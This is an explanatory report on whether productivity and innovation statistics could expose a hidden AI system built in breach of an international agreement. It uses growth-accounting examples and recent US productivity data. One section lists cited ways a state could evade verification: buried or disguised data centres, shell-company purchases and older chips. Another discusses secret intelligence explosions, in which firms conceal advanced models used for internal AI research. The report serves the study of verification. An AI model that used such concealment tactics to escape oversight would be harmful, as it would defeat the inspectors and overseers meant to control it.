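# Economic and innovation anomalies as evidence of an undeclared AI capability

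## Why look for a hidden AI in economic data?

Economic and innovation anomalies are changes in a measured series, such as output per hour, patent counts, new drugs or exports, that are larger than expected from the series' past behaviour and known causes. Researchers who study how states could verify one another's compliance with limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that such a change might point to an undeclared capability, meaning an advanced AI system that a state or company has in breach of an agreement and has not reported. A state that breaks an agreement usually wants something in return, such as richer industry, better medicines or stronger weapons, and these gains may be harder to hide than a building or a computer program.

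No such agreement exists yet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would hold talks on the subject by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from their talks included the point, and Trump has said he opposes "globalist regulation" of the technology. Technical work on verification, which means checking whether parties keep to an agreement, is well ahead of the diplomacy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that verification is needed because states may refuse to limit their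 own AI if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same.

### What an agreement would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would regulate training runs, the computations that produce models, by the number of arithmetic operations they take. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. Two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a signatory could not lawfully repeat either run.

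According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft would also require signatories to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that many. The draft would control or prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

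Existing AI systems would remain in use, and the draft expressly permits narrow applications in medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Lawful AI would therefore keep changing the figures in fields where investigators might look for signs of a forbidden system.

Looser agreements are also possible. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers one in which the United States and China only declare large training runs in advance and submit them to monitoring. Under that agreement, a declared model and an undeclared one could be identical and have the same effects on the economy. The violation would be the failure to declare the training run, which would not appear in production figures.

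### Why direct checks might miss a secret project

Most verification proposals start from chips because only a handful of firms make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the machines that TSMC uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through this supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training, which splits one run across several locations, will let scattered sites train a model together. Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory, and Baker and colleagues concede that chips already sold pose a challenge.

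A large, steady electricity load does not by itself identify an AI facility. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power continuously. The same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, probably an undercount. A determined state could also make the search harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists a way to evade each detection method that an outside power could use without permission. The evasions include burying the data centre and pumping its heat into a lake, building it inside a power plant, buying through shell companies, and using older or domestically made chips.

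People who work on a secret AI project may also reveal it, and Baker and colleagues put considerable weight on whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. Large projects employ many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Yet a violator could confine the work to a small group under close surveillance, and AI systems that write code and run experiments reduce the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues also describe technical safeguards, such as security features inside chips and sensors attached to them, but they expect a capable state to get round these until researchers have made substantial progress.

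Research is even harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of their algorithmic innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is half the size at which MIRI's draft would start supervising a cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. He calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. Verification becomes harder still once AI can do most AI research, because a covert project would then need only computing power and a few human experts.

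Even perfect surveillance of chips would miss some advances in AI capability. Daley points out that computing power is a warning indicator and that capability can change independently of it. Better algorithms let a training run below the computing threshold produce the capabilities the threshold was meant to prevent, and a model can gain new abilities after training by using more computation on each answer.

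### Looking at effects instead

Baker and colleagues state the alternative most clearly, though in only two sentences and a footnote. They say that open-source information (news reports, social media posts and other public material) could reveal forbidden deployment through its economic, scientific or military impacts. They add that these impacts might not become evident before the deployment does harm or confers an unfair advantage.

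Baker and colleagues give two reservations in the footnote. A violator might use the system inside a single organisation, for instance to do further AI research, and so delay any wider effect on society. Even when an advance becomes visible, it may be hard to determine quickly whether it reflects ordinary processes, AI that complies with the agreement, or AI that does not. They leave open whether longer study could eventually separate the three explanations, but they doubt whether an answer would arrive while it was still useful.

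They therefore list the idea among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which they consider too narrow or too easy to circumvent to be the basis of a verification regime. A weak mechanism can still be useful in combination with others. In their example, a state that hides a data centre from satellites by building it under water must hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, whose staff may talk. Similarly, a state that had to disguise an industrial boom would need help from people who would know about the disguise.

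Economic evidence fits poorly with the standards that other writers have set. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are early, appearing before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and reliable, making it very likely that a violation is detected. A gain in output is itself an advantage, so by the time it shows in the figures, it is too late to count as early. Daley similarly objects that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information, "not a warning". If the agreement bans training, economic effects always come too late to meet Daley's standard, because the model must exist before anyone can use it. They are somewhat more useful under a ban on deployment, one of the possible rules that Baker and colleagues list, because use is then the violation and its first effects may appear before most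 of the harm occurs.

Specialists have done little with the idea since. Scher's paper of June 2026 catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations, and none of them is an economic indicator. The closest is a test of AI models for unexplained gains in capability. If an agreement freezes computing power and research, capabilities should not rise, so a rise suggests that somebody has broken the rules. Scher treats such a rise only as grounds for further investigation, and the test doesn't work if inspectors can't access the model. He also mentions financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, but that concerns a project's inputs rather than its output.

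The omission may not mean much, because Scher left out the mechanisms he thought least promising without listing them, and his subject is research, which can go on for a long time before anything reaches a market. Still, the ten methods in Wasil and colleagues' paper also cover inputs and facilities (power, hardware imports, payments, buildings and chips). The paper does contain a precedent for checking one kind of record against another. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and used the discrepancies to suggest that officials exaggerated the growth. A search for a hidden AI in the economy would use a similar comparison to check whether output has grown by more than the known inputs can explain.

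### The chain from a hidden model to a finding

Suppose a government secretly trains a forbidden model and uses it to plan work in the country's shipyards. An inspector abroad can learn of the model from the shipyards' results only if five links hold in turn: capability, use, output, measurement and attribution.

Capability means the model can do something valuable that engineers and lawful software don't already do. Use means the government lets the yards have the model on a scale large enough to matter. The use condition fails if the model never leaves a research institute, which is the case Baker and colleagues describe in their first reservation.

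The output link requires the use to raise something that people count, in this case ships per hour of work. Labour productivity is output per hour worked: a bakery that turns out 200 loaves from ten hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. That figure can rise simply because the baker has bought a second oven, so economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. The usual method weights the growth of each input by its share of costs and subtracts the result from the growth of output:

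TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose the bakery's hours rise by 5%, its ovens and premises by 10% and its loaves by 10%, and that wages make up 60% of its costs. The inputs account for 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points, and the remaining 3 are TFP growth. A better recipe, a cleverer shift plan or a hidden AI would all show up in that remainder. If the statisticians do not know about the computers that run the AI, what those computers contribute ends up there too, as does every error in the other figures.

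Measurement is the fourth link. Somebody must record the output honestly, soon enough and in enough detail, then compare it with a baseline, the course the series would be expected to take without the hidden AI. To judge whether a January gas bill is too high, for example, a family compares it with what the house would normally burn in such weather. Nobody can observe the baseline for a shipyard or a national economy directly, so an analyst has to estimate it. The estimate must include the lawful AI that the yards would have adopted anyway, which is new and hard to forecast.

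Once an anomaly is found, attribution means establishing what caused it. The yards may have done better for ordinary reasons, such as a new dock, a subsidy or a run of similar orders. They may also have adopted permitted scheduling software, or they may have the forbidden model. Arms control negotiators faced a simpler version of this problem. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The gap mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. The task is harder with AI because analysts must also tell permitted software from a forbidden model, as if the treaty had allowed some explosions and banned others of the same size.

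If any of the first four links fails, the hidden AI produces no anomaly that an inspector could see. If only attribution fails, the anomaly is visible, but nobody can say what caused it. Suppose each link held four times in five, given that the earlier ones had held. A hidden AI would then produce a visible anomaly about two times in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), and an inspector would both see the anomaly and trace it to the AI about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These odds are invented for illustration, but they show why a lack of anomalies is only weak evidence of a state's innocence.

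Two more terms help describe the opposite error, an anomaly with no hidden AI behind it. A base rate is how often an anomaly of a given kind occurs when no hidden AI exists. A smoke alarm that sounds on 5 of every 100 evenings without a fire has a base rate of 5%. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hidden AI exists than if none does. If the same alarm sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings with a fire, its likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5, or 19.

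A likelihood ratio of 19 can still be far from proof. If fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand, the odds of a fire before the alarm sounds are 1 to 999. The alarm raises them to 19 to 999, so the chance of a fire is still only about 2%, and the household should check the kitchen before calling the fire brigade. Now suppose the family starts frying food and false alarms double, to 10 evenings in 100. The alarm detects fires as well as before, but its likelihood ratio halves to 9.5. Permitted AI could weaken economic evidence in the same way, because every surprising gain from lawful systems raises the rate of such gains that an inspector should expect without a hidden AI.

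## How large a gain could a hidden AI produce?

When a technology makes part of an economy's work cheaper, national productivity rises roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Economists call this Hulten's rule, after Charles Hulten, who published the underlying theorem in 1978. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of it to estimate how much AI will add to output:

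TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

A family that spends 2% of its income on bread saves 0.5% of its income if bread becomes 25% cheaper and it buys the same amount. Similar arithmetic applies to a national economy. If the government with the secret model uses it throughout an industry that makes up 2% of GDP, and costs there fall by 25%, national TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

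The 0.5% gain is a one-time rise in the level of TFP. If the industry takes five years to adopt the model, TFP grows by an extra 0.1 percentage points a year for those five years and then returns to its old growth rate. Growth would stay higher only if the model kept cutting costs or spread to other industries. The gain is much easier to see in the industry's own figures, where it is 25%, than in the national figures, where it is 0.5%.

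Even 0.5% may overstate what the forbidden model contributes. If lawful software would have cut the industry's costs by 15% anyway, the forbidden model accounts for only the other 10 points, and the national gain over the baseline is 0.2%.

### How much computing a state could hide

An AI system needs chips to run as well as to train, so the number of hidden chips limits how much work a secret model can do. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones.

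Those results assume that nobody was trying to hide the site. The paper concludes that if a state does try, inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research at finding such sites.

Records of who owns the world's chips give a looser limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known firms and some unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A single violator is unlikely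 to hold them all. The limit does not cover a state that secretly runs the forbidden model on declared chips, but such a state would have to deceive the monitors at those sites.

The number of workers one chip could replace depends on the model, and the ten assumed here is an illustrative guess. At that rate, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would do the work of a million people. In a country with 160 million workers, about as many as the United States, that would add 0.625% to labour. If wages make up 60% of costs, the growth-accounting formula gives an output gain of 0.6 × 0.625%, or about 0.4%, all of which would show up as TFP.

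The answer changes a great deal with the two inputs:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 1 worker per chip | 10 workers per chip | 100 workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 0.01% of output | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% | about 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | about 4% | over 30% |

A gain of 0.04% disappears when a statistics office rounds growth to one decimal place. At the other extreme, a million chips that each replaced a hundred people would add 100 million workers to a workforce of 160 million, and the extra output would be hard to pass off as ordinary growth. The calculation overstates the gain in both cases, because it spreads the extra workers evenly over all jobs, including nursing and bricklaying, which software on a hidden server cannot do.

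### Why output rises by less than the work

The calculation also assumes the hidden workers' efforts turn into finished goods as readily as everyone else's. Evidence from software, where AI use is most advanced, suggests they would not. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared their later activity.

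One study looked at three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

The gain shrinks from stage to stage. Agents working alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests (changes submitted for a colleague's approval) by 65%, and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to people still having to review the changes and decide when a product is ready. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the third generation, because those agents cannot publish software directly.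 The 30% therefore comes from the two earlier generations.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Buses and drivers have an elasticity close to zero, because a company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh bus. An elasticity of 0.25 can be written out as follows, giving the two inputs equal weight for simplicity and starting each of them at 1:

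output of a stage = [½ × (work arriving)⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the work arriving and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies the work by ten, output rises by 26%, and adding more work doesn't raise it beyond that. If the 26% increase then feeds into a second stage of the same kind, the final gain is only 10%.

The number of releases may still overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a broad increase since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Demirer and colleagues also left out software that companies write for their own use, where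 much of a secret model's code would probably go, and they warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

Secrecy would make the bottleneck worse. Reviewers must either know about the hidden model or believe a false account of where its work came from, and a government that wants few people to know will have few reviewers. The bottleneck would ease if the forbidden model could check its own work reliably, and that ability might be a reason to build it.

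### Research pays more, but later

A million artificial workers would make a far bigger difference in research than in the economy as a whole. If the country has 1.5 million human researchers (again a figure assumed for the example), the hidden AI would enlarge its research workforce by two-thirds. Research results also accumulate. A planner's work has to be done again next year, but every firm that learns a cheaper way of making steel can keep using it.

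Two-thirds more researchers will produce less than two-thirds more progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers speed up research only to the extent that it can be split into useful tasks, done simultaneously and put back together. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and research normally adds 1% a year to TFP, then two-thirds more researchers would raise that to 1.29% a year (√1.67 ≈ 1.29). The extra 0.29 points a year would add up to more than the one-off gain of 0.4% from ordinary work in less than a year and a half.

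The year and a half begins only when the discoveries reach the economy. Someone first has to test a new material, design products around it, build the factory and persuade customers to buy, and a hidden AI can shorten only some of these steps. If they take five years in total, a model put to use in 2030 adds nothing to measured TFP before 2035, even though the country's laboratories have been working faster since 2030.

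Research also has human bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such steps weak links because they limit the whole process however fast the other steps become, and he concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI does the vast majority of them.

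### AI kept for AI research

The most valuable use of a secret model may be to build a better one. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility in their footnote, and two essays about AI companies give reasons to expect it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems that do AI research improve very rapidly, a company would use its best systems mainly for its own research. It could pay for the work by selling weaker models or by supplying fields such as quantitative finance, where small teams earn a great deal from good analysis. The essay puts the cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as its main case, and describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

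Work of this kind does not appear in economic statistics as a surprising gain. The result is not sold, so it does not add to sales or exports, and factories do not become more productive until someone uses the improved model outside the laboratory. The project's spending on chips, electricity and salaries may appear in official records, but data centres that serve the public look much like those that run internal research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that an outsider might notice that a company has more computing power than its public products need. A company could guard against this by offering small, cheap models that perform about as well as its rivals' models and using most of its chips for research.

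The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar prediction about AGI, which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives a guess of three to nine months for the usual gap between a frontier capability's first appearance and its announcement, and predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would wait longer. These guesses concern companies that break no treaty, and a violator would have stronger reasons to stay silent. The paper also predicts that China's government would learn of an American project anyway. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress, but Soviet spies discovered it without economic statistics.

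Internal research could also loosen the limit set by the number of hidden chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that make each automated researcher better from efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more researchers. In the paper's model, AI progress cannot keep accelerating without efficiency gains, because the number of researchers stays fixed. If efficiency doubled every year, the 100,000 chips that initially did the work of a million people would do the work of eight million after three years. Used in the ordinary economy, that would be worth 3% of output instead of 0.4%. An inspector might therefore see nothing for three years and then a much larger change than the original hardware would suggest.

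That projection leaves out the chips that experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing. One version of its model implies that it can, but the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading models, implies that labour and computing must grow together. If the second version is right, a million automated researchers at a hidden site would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and the site could not order more chips without risking discovery.

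### Small estimates and explosive ones

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to the economy, even when everybody uses it openly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported that Acemoglu expects total factor productivity to rise by roughly 0.55% over the next decade. An industry that makes up 2% of GDP would produce about the same gain by becoming 25% cheaper.

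Hulten's rule gives much larger answers with other inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can take over (19.9%) by a productivity gain (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%), which gives about 20% over ten years. But the rule requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. If 175.1% is the rise in a worker's hourly output, the labour cost of each task falls by 64%, and the ten-year gain is about 7%. That is still 13 times Acemoglu's figure. It also agrees with the estimate of 0.7 percentage points a year by the economists Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices.

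All these figures leave out AI's effect on research. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* treats this omission as the main fault in Acemoglu's paper and argues that productivity growth could double merely because more fields of science begin to rely on heavy computing.

Economic models that include research can produce explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe two feedback loops. Better technology in one field of research speeds up the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and modelled growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years.

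*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also lets AI automate the production of ideas, but growth in the model accelerates slowly because every task is essential and people still perform some of them. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The measure of past automation is weak, because Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic".

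According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the two camps differ largely over how much the weak links limit the gain. They also assume different AI systems. Acemoglu applies existing estimates of what AI can do and how much it saves, while the explosive models let automation spread until little human work remains. The small estimates are therefore a sensible starting point for a forbidden model that is expected to resemble present systems, but not for one expected to replace people in nearly every task.

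Even then, a secret project could not use every source of growth in the explosive models. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the literature on growth and AI, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines took over all production, including the production of more machines. They are less sure that automating research alone would do this. A state could hardly hide an economy of self-reproducing factories. The project also could not use the second loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, because a model that no industry uses raises no output to pay for further research. It could still use the loop inside AI research, where better models help to design their successors. Whether that loop can run for long on a fixed stock of hidden chips depends largely on whether researchers can substitute for computing power, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point.

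## Does openly used AI show in productivity figures?

The method can be tested in the United States, where advanced AI is openly used. According to Mint, 19% of employees told Gallup in June 2025 that they used AI at least a few times a week. If economists cannot find the effect of this AI in some of the world's best statistics, an inspector could hardly expect to find a hidden AI of similar strength and spread in another country's data.

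Openly used AI offers a way to test whether productivity figures can reveal AI's effects, but nobody knows how much AI has raised American output. If the figures show no effect, either the test is weak or the effect is very small. Of the five links between a model and a finding, capability and use clearly hold here, but output, measurement and attribution are in doubt.

### How much faster is productivity growing?

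The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published preliminary productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, or about 0.9% within the quarter. Output grew at an annualised 3.7% and hours worked at only 0.1%. Over the full year productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

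One quarter is weak evidence. Economists had expected 2.8%, and the Bureau raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% on the same day (Mutikani 2026, *US weekly jobless claims at 57-year lows*). Longer averages are steadier, but the size of the speed-up then depends on which years an analyst compares. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026) compares growth since 2022 with growth in 2013–2019 and finds that it has nearly doubled. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, goes back to 2004 and finds hardly any acceleration.

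| Source | Earlier growth in output per hour | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 1.3% a year, 2013–2019 | 2.4% a year since 2022 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, in ANI | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 | 2.2% a year since late 2019 |
| Klein | slightly under 2% a year, 2004–2019 | about 2% to mid-2026 |

An inspector would report an anomaly of 1.1 percentage points using 2013–2019 as the baseline, but almost none using Klein's approach.

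The larger figure is also about what some economists expect from AI. Citigroup's economists, as reported by Mint, concluded from academic studies that AI could add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But the official speed-up dates from the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Stephen Stanley, chief US economist at Santander US Capital Markets, told Mutikani that AI "has yet to make a noticeable contribution". He attributes the speed-up to new ways of working that businesses improvised during the pandemic and kept.

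### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the AI take-off had become visible. Carrigan (2026) quotes the main passage in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*. The government had cut its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while GDP grew at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025. Since output was strong and there were fewer workers than previously estimated, Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025. The average for the previous decade was 1.4%, according to The Decoder.

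Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a new technology first spend years on training, software and reorganisation, which add little to measured output, and the gains come later. In his view, American firms are now moving from the investment phase to the gains.

The job revision explains only a small part of the 1.3-point productivity acceleration, despite its prominence in this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the estimate of jobs added in 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference is 0.25% of a workforce of about 160 million, so it raises output per worker by about a quarter of a point. The rest must come from elsewhere, including the strong GDP figure, which The Decoder cautions may reflect spending on AI infrastructure. A new data centre adds to GDP while it is under construction, before any of its customers become more productive.

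According to Mint, Goldman Sachs found that the pickup in productivity was concentrated in technology and related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting, where AI has some of its strongest uses. Goldman thought it was too early to credit AI with all of it. In a November 2026 survey of service companies, employment shrank while new orders rose to their highest level in nearly five years, according to The Standard's *US labor market resilient as weekly jobless claims drop to 57-1/2-year low* (2026). Some respondents said they were using AI to cover the extra work, and others mentioned retirements.

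Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. Fortune reports that he also found no evidence of it in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large listed firms outside the seven technology giants. Saving time does not always increase output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some data are based on the assumption that workers use all the time they save productively. If an accountant finishes a report an hour early and takes on no other work, her firm's output per paid hour does not change.

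### Labour hoarding and the industry test

CSIS attributes the speed-up to labour hoarding, in which firms keep staff they don't currently need because they expect business to recover. A restaurant that needs eight cooks may keep ten through a slump. When it lets two go and serves the same number of meals, meals per hour of work rise by 25%, although nobody cooks any faster.

The national totals fit this explanation. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. CSIS concedes that an AI that let firms do the same work with fewer people could also produce these totals. It doubts that explanation partly because capital input has also grown more slowly, whereas firms that replace staff with technology usually have to invest in it. This objection would not hold if there were a large error in measuring intangible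 capital, such as software and business methods, which is where much of the early investment goes under Brynjolfsson's J-curve.

CSIS also compares the present with the internet boom of 1995–2000, when output grew about 5% a year instead of its usual 3%. Today output is growing at its usual pace, and hours account for the change in productivity, as they did after the 2009 recession. This comparison is less convincing because the supply of workers has changed. In the 1990s, according to Mint, baby boomers and women were still expanding the labour force. Some of the economists in Mutikani's report think immigration restrictions are now shrinking it. If fewer people are available, output can keep its old pace only if each hour produces more, so steady output growth doesn't rule out a real technological gain.

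Comparing industries avoids part of this difficulty, because a national shock affects the whole economy while AI use differs widely from one industry to another. If AI caused the speed-up, the industries that use it most should have cut the most hours or gained the most productivity. CSIS tried six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or where productivity accelerated through 2024.

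CSIS then replaced the AI measures with an estimate of how many surplus workers each industry had kept through 2021. This estimate did predict the later cutbacks. It remained a strong predictor when CSIS entered it alongside each AI measure in the same regression, which estimates how closely each factor is associated with an outcome while holding the others fixed.

Goldman's finding can still be correct, because a few fast-growing sectors need not produce a pattern across all industries. The CSIS result is good evidence that AI had not raised the productivity of whole industries by 2024, which is all CSIS claims. It does not directly contradict Brynjolfsson, who dates the take-off to 2025, a year for which detailed industry figures did not yet exist. Each further year of fast growth would make labour hoarding a poorer explanation, because a firm can dismiss its surplus staff only once.

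### Removing the effect of harder work

Output per hour also rises when people work harder or machines stand idle less often. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional arm of the US central bank, therefore publishes a version of TFP that removes changes in how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. Economists call it utilisation-adjusted TFP. It is what remains of labour productivity growth after several other contributions:

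labour productivity growth ≈ capital share × growth in capital per hour + labour share × growth in workers' skills + growth in utilisation + adjusted TFP growth

Suppose a bakery sells 2.5% more loaves per hour worked. It has 4% more oven capacity per hour worked, and capital makes up 40% of its costs, so the extra capacity explains 1.6 percentage points of the gain. Its ovens and staff are also busier in the afternoons, which explains another 0.8 points. If the bakers' skills are unchanged, a better recipe or better software can explain only the remaining 0.1 points.

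CSIS reports that US labour productivity grew roughly 2.5% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.07%. The quarterly TFP figures are volatile, but Poleg, in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, smooths them with trailing averages and finds no sustained acceleration in the AI era.

The 0.07% figure is less precise than it looks. Klein explains that output per hour alone combines data on spending and incomes, prices, and hours, all of which are subject to error and revision. Adjusted TFP also requires estimates of capital, skills and utilisation, which add further error.

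The San Francisco Fed's own economists are more hopeful than CSIS. Their *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy moves between long periods of high and low growth and calculates the probability that it is in each. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the chance of a high-growth period at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using adjusted TFP. The economists think investment in AI may have given workers better tools without yet making the economy as a whole more efficient. They saw a similar gap between the two measures in the mid-1990s, early in a boom that became obvious only later.

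CSIS's finding that capital has grown more slowly is compatible with this account. If growth in hours worked slows by more than growth in capital, capital per hour worked grows faster than before.

### AI output that GDP leaves out

AI may already produce a great deal that the national accounts do not record. GDP counts only final goods and services, so it does not separately count AI that a business buys to make something else. When a law firm uses a chatbot to draft a contract, GDP includes the client's fee. The chatbot's contribution appears only if the firm completes more contracts, or if statisticians recognise that its contracts are better.

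In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate US AI output directly. They convert the electricity that AI data centres use into hours of chip time and value those hours at rental prices. By this method, spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for quality by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches each level of performance on standard tests, and correcting for the growing length of models' answers. This price falls by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Together the two changes multiply the output of AI models by about 39 in a year (2.4 × 16 ≈ 39). Computing for research and training, which they assume to be half of the total, grew more slowly after adjusting for quality, but combined AI production still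 rose by more than 2,000% in each year.

The AI sector remains small at market prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it contributed about $250 billion in 2025, close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. They calculate that if every gain in quality had passed directly into final goods and services, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

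Korinek and McKelvey present these numbers as an upper bound, and the true effect is probably far smaller. A sixteen-fold fall in the price of a correct test answer doesn't give a law firm sixteen times as many clients. They do not claim that the missing output materially changes headline figures today, and they accept earlier research finding that the internet's unrecorded value was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

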